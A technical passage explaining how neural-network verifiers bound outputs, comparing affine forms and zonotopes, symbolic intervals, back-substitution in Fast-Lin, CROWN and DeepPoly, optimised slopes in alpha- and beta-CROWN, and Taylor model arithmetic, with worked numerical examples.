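In the original affine arithmetic, nearly every operation adds a symbol, either for an approximation or for rounding. DeepZ adds one only for an approximation, but the number of symbols can still grow large. If an MNIST network has 784 input pixels and 5,000 unstable ReLUs, a form near the output can have 5,784 terms. In a transformer, a single attention head compares every word with every word, including itself, so a text of 50 words gives 2,500 products of uncertain vectors, and each may need a new symbol.

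Comba and Stolfi's 1993 program kept the growth in noise symbols manageable without losing any information. It left out zero coefficients and reused symbol identifiers. Without reuse, a program with 32-bit identifiers would run out of them after about four billion operations. When a procedure ends, its intermediate results disappear, along with most of the symbols it created. The program then renumbers any new symbols that appear in the returned result and resets its symbol counter to the value it had when the procedure began.

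Reducing the number of symbols further means merging some of them. Suppose

x = 10 + 4ε1 + 0.3ε2 + 0.2ε3 + 0.1ε4,

y = 5 + 2ε1 + 0.2ε2 − 0.2ε3 + 0.1ε4.

The last three terms are small. Adding up their absolute values gives 0.6 for x and 0.5 for y, so a program can replace them with one new symbol per form:

x = 10 + 4ε1 + 0.6ε5, y = 5 + 2ε1 + 0.5ε6.

The forms now contain three symbols between them instead of four, and the ranges of x and y haven't changed. With 1,000 small symbols, the result would still have only three. The merged forms no longer show that the small errors in x and y are related, and this matters most when the large terms cancel, as they do in x − 2y:

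| Treatment of the small terms | Range of x | Range of x − 2y | Range of x − x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all symbols | [5.4, 14.6] | [−0.8, 0.8] | 0 |
| One new symbol per form | [5.4, 14.6] | [−1.6, 1.6] | 0 |
| A separate number without a symbol | [5.4, 14.6] | [−1.6, 1.6] | [−1.2, 1.2] |
| The same new symbol in both forms | [5.4, 14.6] | [−0.4, 0.4], unsound | 0 |
| Convert x and y to intervals | [5.4, 14.6] | [−9.6, 9.6] | [−9.2, 9.2] |

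The unsound row shows why x and y need different new symbols. If both used ε5, the program would treat their small errors as always rising and falling together, but they may not.

Rump and Kashiwagi discuss two remedies. The first is garbage collection, which deletes symbols whose coefficients are zero in every variable still in use. This loses nothing, but it requires a list of those variables, which MATLAB doesn't provide. The second is to move small terms into the separate error number, for example those below a fixed fraction of the largest term. They warn that even very small coefficients may matter later, as the example of x − 2y shows. Moving a term out of one form also doesn't remove its symbol from the others, so the total number of symbols falls only after garbage collection. They cite a more careful method that Kashiwagi presented in 2012, which also requires a list of all the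 active variables.

### Girard's reduction and DeepT's

Girard's 2005 method for zonotopes does the same thing geometrically. Each symbol corresponds to a segment, and the method replaces some segments with a box that encloses their sum. In the example, the segments for ε2, ε3 and ε4 are (0.3, 0.2), (0.2, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.1). The smallest box around their sum has half-widths of 0.6 and 0.5, the coefficients of ε5 and ε6 above. This replacement doubles the zonotope's area from 7 to 14.

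Girard scores each segment by adding the absolute values of its entries and subtracting the largest, then puts the lowest-scoring segments into the box. ε1 scores 6 − 4 = 2, while the other three score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so ε1 stays. A segment parallel to an axis scores 0 however long it is, because a box can enclose it exactly.

DeepT, the transformer verifier, also gives each variable one new symbol for all the terms it removes. It scores each symbol by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients across all variables, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring symbols. In the example, the scores are 6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If DeepT kept one symbol, it would keep ε1 and produce the same result as Girard's method.

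Both methods therefore use an operation that was already available in 1993. Converting an affine form to an interval and back replaces all of its symbols with one new symbol, and Girard's method and DeepT do this to only some of them. They add a rule for choosing which symbols to merge, and their rules can disagree. If x also contained a term 3ε7 that appeared in no other form, Girard's score for it would be 0 and DeepT's would be 3. Girard's method would correctly merge it first, because a symbol that appears in only one form carries no relation to any other quantity. But its score accounts only for the variables in the zonotope. If a quantity outside the zonotope also contains ε7, merging it removes a link that a later calculation might need.

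## Separate upper and lower lines, and substitution back to the input

Zonotope verifiers have to limit their noise symbols because every unstable ReLU adds one. A second family of verifiers uses no noise symbols and instead keeps two linear expressions for each neuron, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. Replacing an activation function with a lower and an upper line is called *linear relaxation*, and bounding neurons by expressions instead of numbers is called *symbolic bound propagation*. ReluVal, Neurify, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, the best-known early examples, all appeared between April 2018 and January 2019. They differ in the lines they use for an unstable ReLU and in whether they write a neuron's bounds in terms of the network's inputs or the previous layer.

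### Two equations in the inputs

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which stores a lower and an upper equation for every neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To get a neuron's upper equation, it multiplies positive weights by the upper equations of the previous layer and negative weights by the lower ones.

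The example in the ReluVal paper has inputs s in [4, 6] and t in [1, 5], hidden neurons 2s + 3t and s + t, and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first. Interval arithmetic gives the hidden neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], and the output the range [0, 22]. Both hidden neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing and ReluVal can subtract the second equation from the first to get s + 2t, which has the exact range [6, 16].

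No single equation describes an unstable ReLU, so ReluVal replaces the lower equation with 0. It also replaces the upper equation with its largest value, unless that equation is positive everywhere. In the small network from the earlier sections, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. ReluVal gives each output the range [0, 2] and their sum y the range [0, 4], the same as plain intervals. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, symbolic equations reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67% on average. If the bounds are still too wide, ReluVal bisects the input region.

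The same group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps an equation at unstable ReLUs too. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replace ReLU(z) for z in [l, u] by

lower line: u/(u − l) · z,

upper line: u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Neurify's two lines are the lower and upper edges of DeepZ's parallelogram. Neurify applies the lower line to the lower equation and the upper line to the upper equation, using each equation's own range for l and u. The largest error of either line is −lu/(u − l), which is 1 for the range [−2, 2], whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound can be too high by 2. Wang and colleagues report that the new lines cut, on average, 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's method. On the small network, however, Neurify gives y the range [−1, 3], which has a better upper bound than ReluVal's but a worse lower one.

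A pair of equations in the inputs records how a neuron depends on the inputs, but not which approximation errors it shares with other neurons. Let a1 = ReLU(z1), and suppose two neurons in the next layer compute a1 + 3 and a1 + 2. Both are stable, and their difference is always 1. Neurify's lines put a1 between 0.5z1 and 0.5z1 + 1, so the first neuron is at most 0.5z1 + 4, the second is at least 0.5z1 + 2, and the difference gets the range [0, 2]. Hansen's generalized intervals lose the same information. Affine forms keep it because the error has its own noise symbol, which cancels when one neuron is subtracted from the other.

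### Back-substitution

Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly avoid this loss by waiting. They bound each ReLU only in terms of its own input, and choose between the upper and lower line after they know how the neuron affects the quantity of interest. *Back-substitution* finds an upper bound on an output as follows:

1. It writes the output as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
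3. It writes the inputs of those ReLUs as linear expressions in the previous layer, and adds up the terms that belong to the same neuron.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. It takes the largest value of the final expression over the input region.

For a lower bound, the program reverses the choice in step 2 and takes the smallest value in step 5. In the example with a1 + 3 and a1 + 2, the coefficients of a1 add up to zero before the program has to choose a line, and the difference is exactly 1.

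The lines of an unstable ReLU depend on its input range [l, u], so a program needs these ranges before it can bound the output. It first bounds the neurons of the first layer, then uses back-substitution to bound those of the second, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for every ReLU.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, explain DeepPoly with a network that starts with the same two ReLUs as the small network here. With a2 = ReLU(z2), it continues

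b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2), b2 = ReLU(a1 − a2),

and has the outputs b1 + b2 + 1 and b2. The task is to prove that the first output is always larger. DeepPoly's lines for a1 are 0 and 0.5z1 + 1, and those for a2 are 0 and 0.5z2 + 1. An upper bound on a1 − a2 uses the upper line for a1 and the lower line for a2, which gives 0.5z1 + 1 = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, or at most 2.

DeepPoly bounds the first output by [1, 5.5] and the second by [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which output is larger. When the first step of back-substitution is applied to the first output minus the second, b2 cancels and leaves b1 + 1. Continuing back to the input gives the range [1, 4], so the first output is always larger. This is why verifiers treat the difference between two class scores as an extra output neuron instead of comparing the two ranges.

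Step 5 is easy for other input regions too. If ε limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each input, the largest value of a linear expression is its value at the centre plus ε times a suitable norm of its coefficients. Fast-Lin and CROWN handle such regions without changing the earlier steps, while DeepT needed an extended kind of zonotope.

Rounding can make the sign in step 2 uncertain. DeepPoly stores every coefficient as a narrow interval. If that interval contains zero, DeepPoly uses the neuron's numerical range instead of substituting for the neuron.

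### What it costs to go backwards

Automatic differentiation, the method that computes gradients for training, can also run in two directions. The derivative of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs is a product of matrices, one or two per layer. Forward mode multiplies them starting from the inputs, and the computation grows with the number of inputs. Reverse mode starts from the outputs, and the computation grows with the number of outputs, which is why training uses it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that their bounds on a network's gradient also take less computation when started from the outputs, because networks usually have far fewer outputs than inputs.

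Affine forms correspond to forward mode and back-substitution to reverse mode, but the need for a range at every ReLU removes most of the advantage. Take a network with 784 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output. The sizes of the matrices give these approximate counts for bounding all the hidden neurons:

| Method | Multiplications |
| --- | --- |
| Two equations in the inputs, carried forward | 14 billion |
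| Affine forms, one ReLU in ten unstable | 11 billion |
| Affine forms, every ReLU unstable | 43 billion |
| Back-substitution, parallel lines | 43 billion |
| Back-substitution, separate slopes | 86 billion |

If every ReLU is unstable, affine forms and back-substitution with parallel lines need the same number of multiplications. An affine form in layer k has coefficients for the inputs and for all earlier ReLUs, and back-substitution from layer k passes through all the earlier layers. Both counts grow as O(m²n³) for depth m and width n. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the same bound for CROWN. Affine forms need fewer multiplications when most ReLUs are stable, because a stable ReLU adds no symbol. Back-substitution still has to pass through a stable ReLU that is always active.

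Once the program has the hidden ranges, bounding the single output by back-substitution takes about 10 million multiplications, as many as running the network once. A program can therefore avoid nearly all of the computation by taking the hidden ranges from interval bound propagation and substituting backwards only from the output, though the resulting lines are looser. Affine forms don't allow this shortcut, because the output's form depends on the forms of every earlier layer. As a compromise, DeepPoly's design also allows the program to stop the substitution at an intermediate layer and insert numerical bounds there.

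In automatic differentiation, forward and reverse mode compute the same derivative, but here equations carried forward can give looser bounds than back-substitution, as the difference between a1 + 3 and a1 + 2 showed. Carrying an equation forward requires choosing the upper or lower line before the later weights are known. A noise symbol postpones this choice, because its value 1 stands for the upper edge and −1 for the lower edge, and the program picks one only when it computes the final range.

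### Why parallel lines give the same bounds as a zonotope

Fast-Lin, the verifier of Weng and colleagues, uses back-substitution with the same two parallel lines as Neurify. On the small network, this bounds y between x1 and x1 + 2 and gives the range [−1, 3], the same range as DeepZ's affine forms give.

This agreement holds for every feed-forward ReLU network. DeepZ replaces an unstable ReLU by λz + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)). Fast-Lin's lines are λz and λz + 2μ. Both methods multiply by the same slope λ, so the ReLU's output reaches the final expression with the same coefficient, c. The constants also agree:

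- Fast-Lin's upper bound adds 2μc if c is positive and nothing if c is negative.
- DeepZ adds cμ + cμε, whose largest value is cμ + |c|μ. This is 2μc if c is positive and 0 if c is negative.

Lower bounds match in the same way. The first layer has the same ranges under both methods, so its ReLUs get the same λ and μ. The same argument then applies to each later layer.

Singh and colleagues state this equivalence in the DeepPoly paper but don't derive it. The equivalence explains why they had measured equal precision for DeepZ and Fast-Lin. DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast, which is consistent with the counts above, though the two programs also differ in language and implementation.

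Wong and Kolter had derived bounds quite differently, from the dual of a linear program. Weng and colleagues also note that, for one choice of the dual variables, Wong and Kolter's procedure for bounding each layer is the same as Fast-Lin's.

### Freeing the lower slope

The best upper line for an unstable ReLU is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the lower line, αz is a sound bound for any slope α from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin sets α to the slope of the chord. CROWN and DeepPoly choose α separately, using whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines, which is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if it is smaller.

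Fast-Lin's slope instead minimises the lower line's largest error. On the range [−1, 3], its slope of 0.75 gives a largest error of 0.75 and an area of 1.5 between the line and the ReLU. A slope of 1 increases the largest error to 1 but reduces the area to 0.5.

On the small network, the choice of lines leads to these ranges:

| Verifier | Lower line | Upper line | Range of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
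| ReluVal | 0 | 2 | [0, 4] |
| Neurify, Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 0.5z | 0.5z + 1 | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN | z | 0.5z + 1 | [−2, 3] |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 0.5z + 1 | [0, 3] |
| True range | | | [0, 2] |

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) calls DeepPoly and CROWN algorithmically equivalent, but their rows differ. Here u equals |l|, so a lower line of slope 0 or 1 leaves the same area between the upper and lower lines. DeepPoly's published rule picks 0 in a tie, and CROWN's picks 1. The methods have no deeper difference on ReLU networks, but the example shows that the area is a poor guide to the final bound.

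A single affine form can't represent DeepPoly's two lines. Between 0 and 0.5z + 1, the vertical gap grows from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, so the possible pairs of input and output fill a triangle. An affine form adds the same ±δ at every z, so its pairs fill a parallelogram. This is why no single slope gave y both the lower bound 0 and the upper bound 3.

Intersecting the affine result with ordinary intervals, as INTLAB does, also yields [0, 3] for y. Separate slopes can give tighter bounds than this intersection. For example, the true range of a1 − a2 − x1/2 is [−2.5, 1.5]. DeepPoly's lines bound it above by 0.5z1 + 1 − x1/2 = 0.5x2 + 1, which is at most 1.5, and DeepPoly's lower bound is also exact. DeepZ's forms give [−2.5, 2.5], and intersecting the ranges of a1 and a2 with intervals doesn't tighten this.

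Zhang and colleagues measured the gain on larger networks. For each of 100 test images, they computed the largest perturbation per pixel at which the verifier could still rule out a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

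The certified perturbations grew by 21% and 26%. Zhang and colleagues write that CROWN took less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but on the MNIST network it took 2.3 times as long. One would expect a factor of about two, because the upper and lower bounds no longer share their coefficients and each needs its own substitution.

In the DeepPoly paper's experiments, DeepPoly was more precise than AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on every benchmark. On the MNIST network with 610 units it was also the fastest of the four.

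The verifiers differ more on sigmoid and tanh. If the input range includes zero, DeepPoly uses the same two min-range lines as DeepZ. CROWN's upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve to the right of zero, and its lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of zero. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], CROWN's lines are the parallel Chebyshev lines, with slope 0.204 and an error of 0.027 on either side of their midline. DeepPoly's lines have an error of 0.171, so the two methods are not equivalent here. On asymmetric input ranges, CROWN's two slopes generally differ.

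Zhang and colleagues also allowed quadratic bounds on each activation. Substituting these back one layer produces a quadratic expression, and the program has to search for its maximum instead of calculating it directly. They tested this version only on two-layer networks.

### Slopes chosen by optimisation

Which slope is best depends on the property to be proved. For the small network, the lower lines α1·z1 and α2·z2 add up to

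(α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2,

whose smallest value is −2 times the larger slope. To prove y ≥ 0, both slopes must be 0. To prove y ≥ x1, the program has to bound y − x1, and the coefficient of x1 becomes α1 + α2 − 1. Now slopes of 0 give the bound −1, slopes of 1 also give −1, and slopes of 0.5 give 0, which is exact. DeepPoly therefore fails to prove y ≥ x1, while Fast-Lin and DeepZ succeed. Its better results on benchmarks are an empirical finding, and don't follow from its choice of lines.

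α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2021, removes the fixed rule. It starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to every α, and adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten that bound. Every α between 0 and 1 is sound, so the program can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The upper lines stay fixed as functions of l and u, but slopes in earlier layers can also tighten the ranges of later ReLUs and so improve their upper lines.

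The optimisation runs on auto_LiRPA, a library that many of the same researchers released in 2020. It extends back-substitution from layered networks to general computation graphs, in which one result may feed several later operations. Each type of operation has its own linear bounds. The library works backwards from the output and adds up all the coefficients that reach a node before substituting for that node. This is step 3 of the algorithm above, and it resembles how training software accumulates gradients. auto_LiRPA also has a forward mode, which carries a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs through the graph, as Neurify does. This mode is useful when a network has few inputs, and a program can use it for the hidden ranges and then go backwards from the output.

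### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

No choice of slopes improves the upper bound of 3 on the small network. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons have an input of 1, and their upper lines allow each an output of 1.5. The tightest convex region around the graph of one ReLU is the triangle between the chord, the line 0 and the line z, and the point (1, 1.5) lies on its edge. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately must therefore allow this point for both neurons, which gives y = 3.

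*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes this limit as a barrier that Salman and colleagues identified in 2019. A linear program that uses the whole triangle for every neuron, and also solves for the range of every hidden neuron, gives the tightest bounds the barrier allows. Optimised slopes can match these bounds but not improve on them.

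Weng and colleagues' measurements on tiny MNIST networks, with 20 neurons per layer, show how much room there is on each side. The figures are again the average perturbations up to which each method could rule out a wrong class:

| Network | Fast-Lin | Linear programs | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 |
| 3 layers | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 |

Solving the linear programs improved the bounds by only 3% and 7% over Fast-Lin's fixed slopes, while the exact values were more than twice as large. In networks this small, treating neurons separately causes nearly all of the lost precision. CROWN's gains of 21% and 26% suggest that the choice of slope matters more in larger networks, where nobody could compute the exact values.

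Enclosing several ReLUs together is one way past the barrier. The k-ReLU method, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, first bounds combinations of the inputs to a group of ReLUs. In the small network, z1, z2 and z1 + z2 are each at most 2. These bounds are enough to prove the exact upper bound, y ≤ 2, which the ReLUs' separate triangles cannot prove.

The other way is to split the problem into two cases, z1 ≥ 0 and z1 < 0, because the first ReLU is linear in each. Neurify already did this. It split the unstable neuron with the most influence on the output and passed the resulting constraints to a linear solver. Wang and colleagues found it 20 times as fast as ReluVal on average.

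Splitting z1 alone doesn't lower the bound of 3. For z1 < 0 the upper line gives y ≤ 2, but for z1 ≥ 0 it gives y ≤ z1 + 0.5z2 + 1, which is 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. Splitting the z1 ≥ 0 case on z2 lowers its bound to 2, because y = 2·x1 when z2 ≥ 0 and y = z1 when z2 < 0, and neither exceeds 2.

Ordinary back-substitution ignores the condition that defines each case, because its last step ranges over the whole input box. When z1 and z2 are both at least 0, for example, y = 2·x1, and the smallest value over the box is −2, even though x1 can't be negative in this case. β-CROWN (2021), from a group that included the lead authors of both Neurify and CROWN, adds the conditions to the bound. For any β1 and β2 that are at least 0,

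y ≥ y − β1·z1 − β2·z2,

because the subtracted terms can't be negative here. Setting both to 1 turns the right-hand side into 2·x1 − 2·x1 = 0, so y ≥ 0. β-CROWN finds such multipliers by the same kind of gradient steps as α-CROWN finds slopes, so it can process many cases at once on a GPU without a linear solver.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, won the VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2024. PyRAT, whose methods include zonotopes, took second place in 2024, according to its developers. The competition ranks whole programs, including their splitting strategies and hardware use, so the results don't show how much of α,β-CROWN's lead comes from its bounds.

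### Older two-sided and symbolic bounds

DeepPoly's closest acknowledged predecessor is the polyhedra domain, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced for program analysis in 1978. It describes the possible values of a program's variables with any number of linear inequalities, so it can express upper and lower bounds with different slopes, as well as the full triangle around a ReLU. But the triangle has two lower lines, so if a later expression contains p such neurons with positive coefficients, substituting every combination of lines gives 2ᵖ lower bounds. DeepPoly prevents this growth by allowing only one lower and one upper inequality per neuron, each in terms of earlier neurons.

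Jeff Tupper's 1996 master's thesis, *Graphing Equations with Generalized Interval Arithmetic*, comes from computer graphics. In his arithmetic, the two ends of an interval can be functions of the input variables instead of numbers. When these functions are linear, they are the same pair of equations that Neurify and auto_LiRPA's forward mode carry through a network, and the two can have different slopes. Tupper's arithmetic works forwards, one operation at a time, and does not use back-substitution.

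The rewriting step has a precedent in Antoine Miné's work on program analysis from 2004 and 2006. His *linearization* turns an expression into a linear one with intervals as coefficients. For X in [0, 1], it simplifies X − X/4 to 0.75X, which has the range [0, 0.75], whereas plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.25, 1]. In a product of two variables, it replaces one of them by its range. A companion method, symbolic constant propagation, replaces a variable by the expression the program last assigned to it, so terms can cancel across several lines of code. DeepPoly's back-substitution does the same with the neurons of successive layers, and Singh and colleagues cite Miné's 2004 paper for the interval operations that make their coefficients safe under rounding. Unlike DeepPoly, Miné's method has only one linear form per expression, so it doesn't choose between an upper and a lower line based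 on the sign of a coefficient.

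## How Taylor model arithmetic works

Affine forms, zonotopes and the paired lines of network verifiers all describe a quantity by linear expressions. A Taylor model also keeps squares, products and higher powers of the inputs. To enclose a function f on a box with centre x0, an order-n Taylor model (P, I) combines a polynomial P of degree at most n with a remainder interval I, so that

f(x) ∈ P(x − x0) + I for every x in the box.

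Apart from rounding, P is normally the Taylor polynomial of f at x0, and I encloses the difference between f and P. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give the example of eˣ for x between −ln 2 and ln 2, or about ±0.693. The order-2 model is 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. By Taylor's theorem, the polynomial's error is x³/6 times the value of the exponential at some point in the interval. Since |x³| is at most 0.333 and the exponential is at most 2, the size of the error is at most 0.112.

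A program starts with the inputs, whose Taylor models are exact, and combines models one operation at a time instead of applying Taylor's theorem to the whole formula.

### Sums, products and exponentials

To add two Taylor models, the program adds their polynomials and adds their remainder intervals. When it subtracts one model from another, equal terms in the two polynomials cancel, but the widths of the remainder intervals still add up.

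Multiplying (P1, I1) by (P2, I2) takes four steps:

1. Multiply the two polynomials.
2. Keep the terms of degree n or less as the new polynomial.
3. Bound the terms of higher degree over the box and put that interval into the new remainder.
4. Add the ranges of P1·I2, P2·I1 and I1·I2 to the remainder.

For x(10 − x) on [4, 6], let x = 5 + h with h in [−1, 1]. The factors are 5 + h and 5 − h, and their product is 25 − h². An order-2 model keeps both terms, so the remainder is zero and the range is exactly [24, 25]. An order-1 model must move −h² into the remainder, giving 25 + [−1, 0].

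Neher and colleagues multiply the model of eˣ by one for the cosine, 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]. The polynomials give 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4, of which order 2 keeps only 1 + x. The remainder has five parts:

| Part of the product | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| −x³/2 | [−0.167, 0.167] |
| −x⁴/4 | [−0.058, 0] |
| Polynomial of eˣ times remainder of cos x | [0, 0.020] |
| Polynomial of cos x times remainder of eˣ | [−0.112, 0.112] |
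| Product of the two remainders | [−0.002, 0.002] |
| Total | [−0.339, 0.301] |

The paper prints [−0.295, 0.485] for the total, because it multiplies by 0.1 in two places where the cosine's remainder is [0, 0.010].

For the exponential of a model T, the program first splits off the constant term c of its polynomial, so that T = c + S and S is small. It then uses eᵀ = eᶜ · eˢ and replaces eˢ by

1 + S + S²/2 + ... + Sⁿ/n!,

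which needs only sums and products of models. The missing part is Sⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! times the exponential of some number between 0 and S. The program bounds this with interval arithmetic and adds it to the remainder. Sines, logarithms, square roots and reciprocals follow the same pattern with their own series.

Take the exponential of cos x on the same interval. Here c = 1 and S = −x²/2 + [0, 0.010], which lies in [−0.241, 0.010]. At order 2, the x⁴ term of S²/2 goes into the remainder, and the result is

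2.718 − 1.359x² + [−0.007, 0.106].

Neher and colleagues show what goes wrong if a program inserts the cosine into the ready-made model of eˣ without first splitting off the constant. That model holds only up to 0.693, but the cosine reaches 1, and at x = 0 the result is [2.339, 2.662], which excludes the true value, 2.718. Extending the model of eˣ to [−1, 1] makes the calculation sound, but the remainder is then about ±0.504.

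### How fast the remainder shrinks

Let r be the half-width of the input box. By Berz and Makino's scaling theorem, if the remainders of two order-n models shrink at least as fast as rⁿ⁺¹, so do the remainders of their sum, their product and the standard functions applied to them. In a product, every term that moves into the remainder either has degree n + 1 or more, or contains an old remainder. In the exponential, S shrinks like r, so Sⁿ⁺¹ shrinks like rⁿ⁺¹. Making the box ten times narrower therefore reduces an order-5 remainder by a factor of about a million.

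In their definition of a Taylor model, Althoff and colleagues require the function to have n + 1 continuous derivatives on an open set around the box. An unstable ReLU does not have even one. On a computer, the remainder stops shrinking near the level of rounding errors.

One of Makino and Berz's test functions is

sin²(eˣ⁺¹) + cos²(eˣ⁺¹),

which always equals 1. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives [0.62, 1.38]. In Taylor model arithmetic, all the powers of x cancel and the polynomial is 1. The remainders of the two squares don't cancel, but they shrink like rⁿ⁺¹. Makino and Berz also tested a polynomial of degree 18 near x = 2. Their order-12 model had a remainder of about 2·10⁻¹², although that remainder has to cover everything from degree 13 to degree 18.

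### Affine forms and order-1 models

Althoff and colleagues describe interval arithmetic as a Taylor model of order 0 and, when the inputs are intervals, affine arithmetic as one of order 1. This is a useful way to rank the methods by how much of the dependence on the inputs they keep. However, they also note that affine forms are not a special case of Taylor models, because an affine form can have more noise symbols than there are inputs. Neumaier describes the additional symbols as an expansion in the intermediate errors as well as the initial parameters.

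For z = x(10 − x) on [4, 6], the order-1 model is 25 + [−1, 0], so z − z is [−1, 1], as it was with Hansen's generalized intervals, whereas affine arithmetic gave 0. An order-2 model also gives 0, because its polynomial represents z exactly. But eᶻ − eᶻ would leave a remainder at any order. Taylor models represent how a result depends on the inputs in more detail than affine forms do, but they do not track how its errors depend on one another.

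The two methods also use different lines. For √x on [0.25, 1.75], the order-1 Taylor polynomial is the tangent at the centre, 1 + h/2. The square root lies up to 0.125 below it, so even the best possible remainder has a width of 0.125. The usual remainder formula uses the largest second derivative on the interval and gives a width of 0.5625. The Chebyshev line used in affine arithmetic gives a width of 0.093. According to Neumaier, a comparison by Kaucher and Miranker suggests that higher-degree Chebyshev polynomials may also be more accurate than Taylor polynomials, by orders of magnitude.

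### From a small remainder to a tight range

A Taylor model encloses the graph of a function. To bound the function's range, the program still has to bound the range of the polynomial, and that bound can be loose even if the remainder is zero.

On [3, 5], x(10 − x) becomes 24 + 2h − h², where h = x − 4 lies in [−1, 1]. The model is exact, and the true range is [21, 25]. Bounding each term separately gives 24 + [−2, 2] + [−1, 0] = [21, 26]. The upper bound is too high because of the dependency problem, which recurs inside the polynomial since 2h is largest at h = 1 and −h² is largest at h = 0.

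Neumaier's example (1 + x)⁴ is more extreme. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.06, 5.06], because x appears once. An order-4 Taylor model expands the power into 1 + 4x + 6x² + 4x³ + x⁴, and bounding this term by term gives [−1.5, 5.06]. The range is wider because x now appears in four terms, which are bounded as if they were independent.

The way a polynomial is written also affects how tight its bounds are. Althoff and colleagues bound 0.1x³ − 0.5x² + 1 for x in [0, 6], where its values run from about −0.85 to 4.6. The computed range is [−17, 22.6] when the polynomial is written in terms of x, and [−4.4, 6.4] when it is written in terms of x − 3, the distance from the midpoint.

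Makino's doctoral thesis outlines a better method, the *linear dominated range bounder*. It relies on the linear part being larger than the rest, as it usually is on a narrow box away from any maximum or minimum. To improve the upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Find the corner of the box where the linear part is largest.
2. Compute d, the width of everything else, including the remainder.
3. In each variable, discard all points further than d/|c| from that corner, where c is the variable's linear coefficient. Moving that far lowers the linear part by d, more than the other terms can make up.
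4. Rewrite the polynomial around the centre of the smaller box and repeat.

For 24 + 2h − h², the linear part is largest at h = 1. It has slope 2, and −h² varies by at most 1, so the maximum must lie within 1/2 of h = 1, in [0.5, 1]. Around the new centre, 0.75, the polynomial is 24.9375 + 0.5t − t² with t in [−0.25, 0.25], which gives an upper bound of 25.0625. Another round gives 25.004. The bound started at 26 and is now close to the true maximum, 25, without any change to the Taylor model.

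The method stalls if d is so large that step 3 discards nothing. Neumaier shows this for −x1² − ... − xd² when every variable ranges over [0.1w, 1.1w]. He finds that the method stalls with three or more variables, assuming the program bounds each square as a product of two unrelated factors. If the program bounds squares exactly, the method stalls with five or more, and the range is then about 20% too wide however small w is. Shrinking the box usually reduces the relative error, but here it also moves the box closer to the function's maximum.

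A program can instead compute the exact range of the quadratic part and bound only the higher terms separately. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neumaier cites a result by Kreinovich that guaranteeing range bounds whose error is proportional to the square of the box width, with a fixed constant, is already NP-hard, so a method that avoids this growth is unlikely.

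### What the extra terms cost

A full polynomial of order n in d variables has

(n + d choose d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!)

coefficients. With six variables, that is 7 coefficients at order 1, 28 at order 2 and 8,008 at order 10. With 784 variables, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, order 2 already needs 308,505 coefficients and order 3 about 81 million.

Adding two Taylor models takes work proportional to the number of coefficients. Neumaier gives this estimate for every operation, but multiplication takes more work because it combines pairs of terms. For two full models of order 10 in six variables, 646,646 pairs have a total degree of 10 or less. Many practical polynomials have few nonzero terms, which leaves fewer coefficients to add and fewer pairs to multiply.

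Such high orders in few variables suit the problem Berz's group started from, the motion of particles in a circular accelerator. Each particle has six coordinates. Three are its horizontal position, vertical position and energy, each measured against a reference particle. The other three are a momentum for each of the two directions and a timing variable paired with the energy. One turn around the ring is a complicated but only weakly nonlinear map from these six coordinates to their new values. Berz and Hoffstätter (1994) report in *Exact Bounds on the Long Term Stability of Weakly Nonlinear Systems* that protons had to stay inside the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 83-kilometre ring near Dallas, for 100 million turns, and that a Taylor polynomial of about order 10 describes one turn with a relative accuracy of about 10⁻¹².

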